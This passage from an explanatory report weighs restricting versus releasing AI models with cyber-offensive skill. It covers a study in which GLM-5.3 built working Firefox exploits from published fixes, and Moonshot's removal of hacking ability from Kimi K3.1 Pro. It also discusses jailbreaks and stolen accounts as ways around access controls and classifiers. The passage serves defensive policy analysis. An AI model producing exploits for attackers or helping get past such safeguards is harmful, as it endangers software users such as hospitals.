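If restriction gives defenders only four to seven months, its value depends on how they use that time. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, argued in autumn 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos Preview had become public in April. In his view, attacks would have increased sooner, but the kind of risk would have been the same. He pointed out that little had visibly changed more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3, which had similar abilities.

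A wave of critical software flaws then came to light in what some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the argument but admits to being nervous about it and doubts that "fine" was the right word. Lambert also notes that finding an exploit is only one of several steps in a harmful attack.

The quiet month after GLM-5.3 appeared is weak evidence about what would have happened in April. Victims may take months to discover an attack, and by August selected defenders had been using Mythos Preview for about four months. If that head start worked as Fasano and colleagues argue, it may be one reason the month was quiet, though finding a flaw protects users only once they install the repair.

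Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes some security fixes in its code before it ships them to users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested how quickly attackers could exploit this delay by giving GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to work out the original flaws from the fixes. It built a working attack on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Anyone who opened the attacker's web page would have had a file stolen from their computer.

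Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. But Ament and colleagues had first spent more than $100,000 on experiments and preparation, and a similar effort against Google's Chrome failed. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after they reported it. Even so, both browsers now get weekly updates, and an attack that takes less than two days can be ready well before the next update.

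A programme that gives defenders early access can create a new danger, because each published fix may show attackers where to look, and defenders with a strong model produce many fixes at once. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers shorten the time between testing and release, and keep fixes private until they can ship them. A laboratory could make this a condition of early access for large software companies, and pay for the extra work at small open-source projects.

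The delay also helps some users much more than others. Suppose a laboratory's restrictions hold attackers back for 180 days. A browser maker that takes 60 days to find and repair a flaw and another week to update most users finishes more than three months before the delay ends. A hospital whose scanner gets new software once a year may still be exposed when the open model arrives. Restriction is worthwhile for the browser maker, but the hospital also needs to isolate the scanner from the rest of its network.

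### Removing skills during training

A laboratory that publishes its model's weights cannot control access, but it can try to make the model less dangerous before release. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, saying it did not want open weights to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot did not set out to teach the model to hack. The skill grew with further training and came partly from security material in the general training data and partly from security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises and is rewarded for success.

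Moonshot removed security-related data from both stages but kept general coding tasks. It then asked the model to write working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, giving it the source code, a short hint and three attempts for each. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the security-related data.

Removing hacking skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro lowered its test score from 90.5% to 81%, doubling the share of tasks it failed. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33.3% on the same test, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. General programming skill probably accounts for much of the rest, since understanding how a program handles memory helps someone exploit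 it. In Moonshot's comparison, another open model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7%. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have beaten it without the removal, so the removal reduced how much the release added to what attackers could already download.

Unlike access controls, removal still works against an attacker with a stolen account or a jailbreak, because neither can unlock a skill the model never learned. An attacker who has the weights could retrain the model on security tasks, but that takes more data and computing than rewording a prompt. Removal also takes the skill away from honest defenders. A hospital can apply for access to Mythos, but it cannot apply for a fuller version of Kimi unless Moonshot hosts one.

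A company that hosts its models could offer a trimmed model to the public and a full one to approved users. It would have to pay for extra training and testing, and the public model would be slightly worse at finding users' mistakes. But a jailbreak of the public model would give an attacker less than if both groups shared one model, as with Fable and Mythos. If the company's results resembled Moonshot's, the attacker would still get a working exploit for about four in five of the test flaws, so the company could not loosen its classifiers much.
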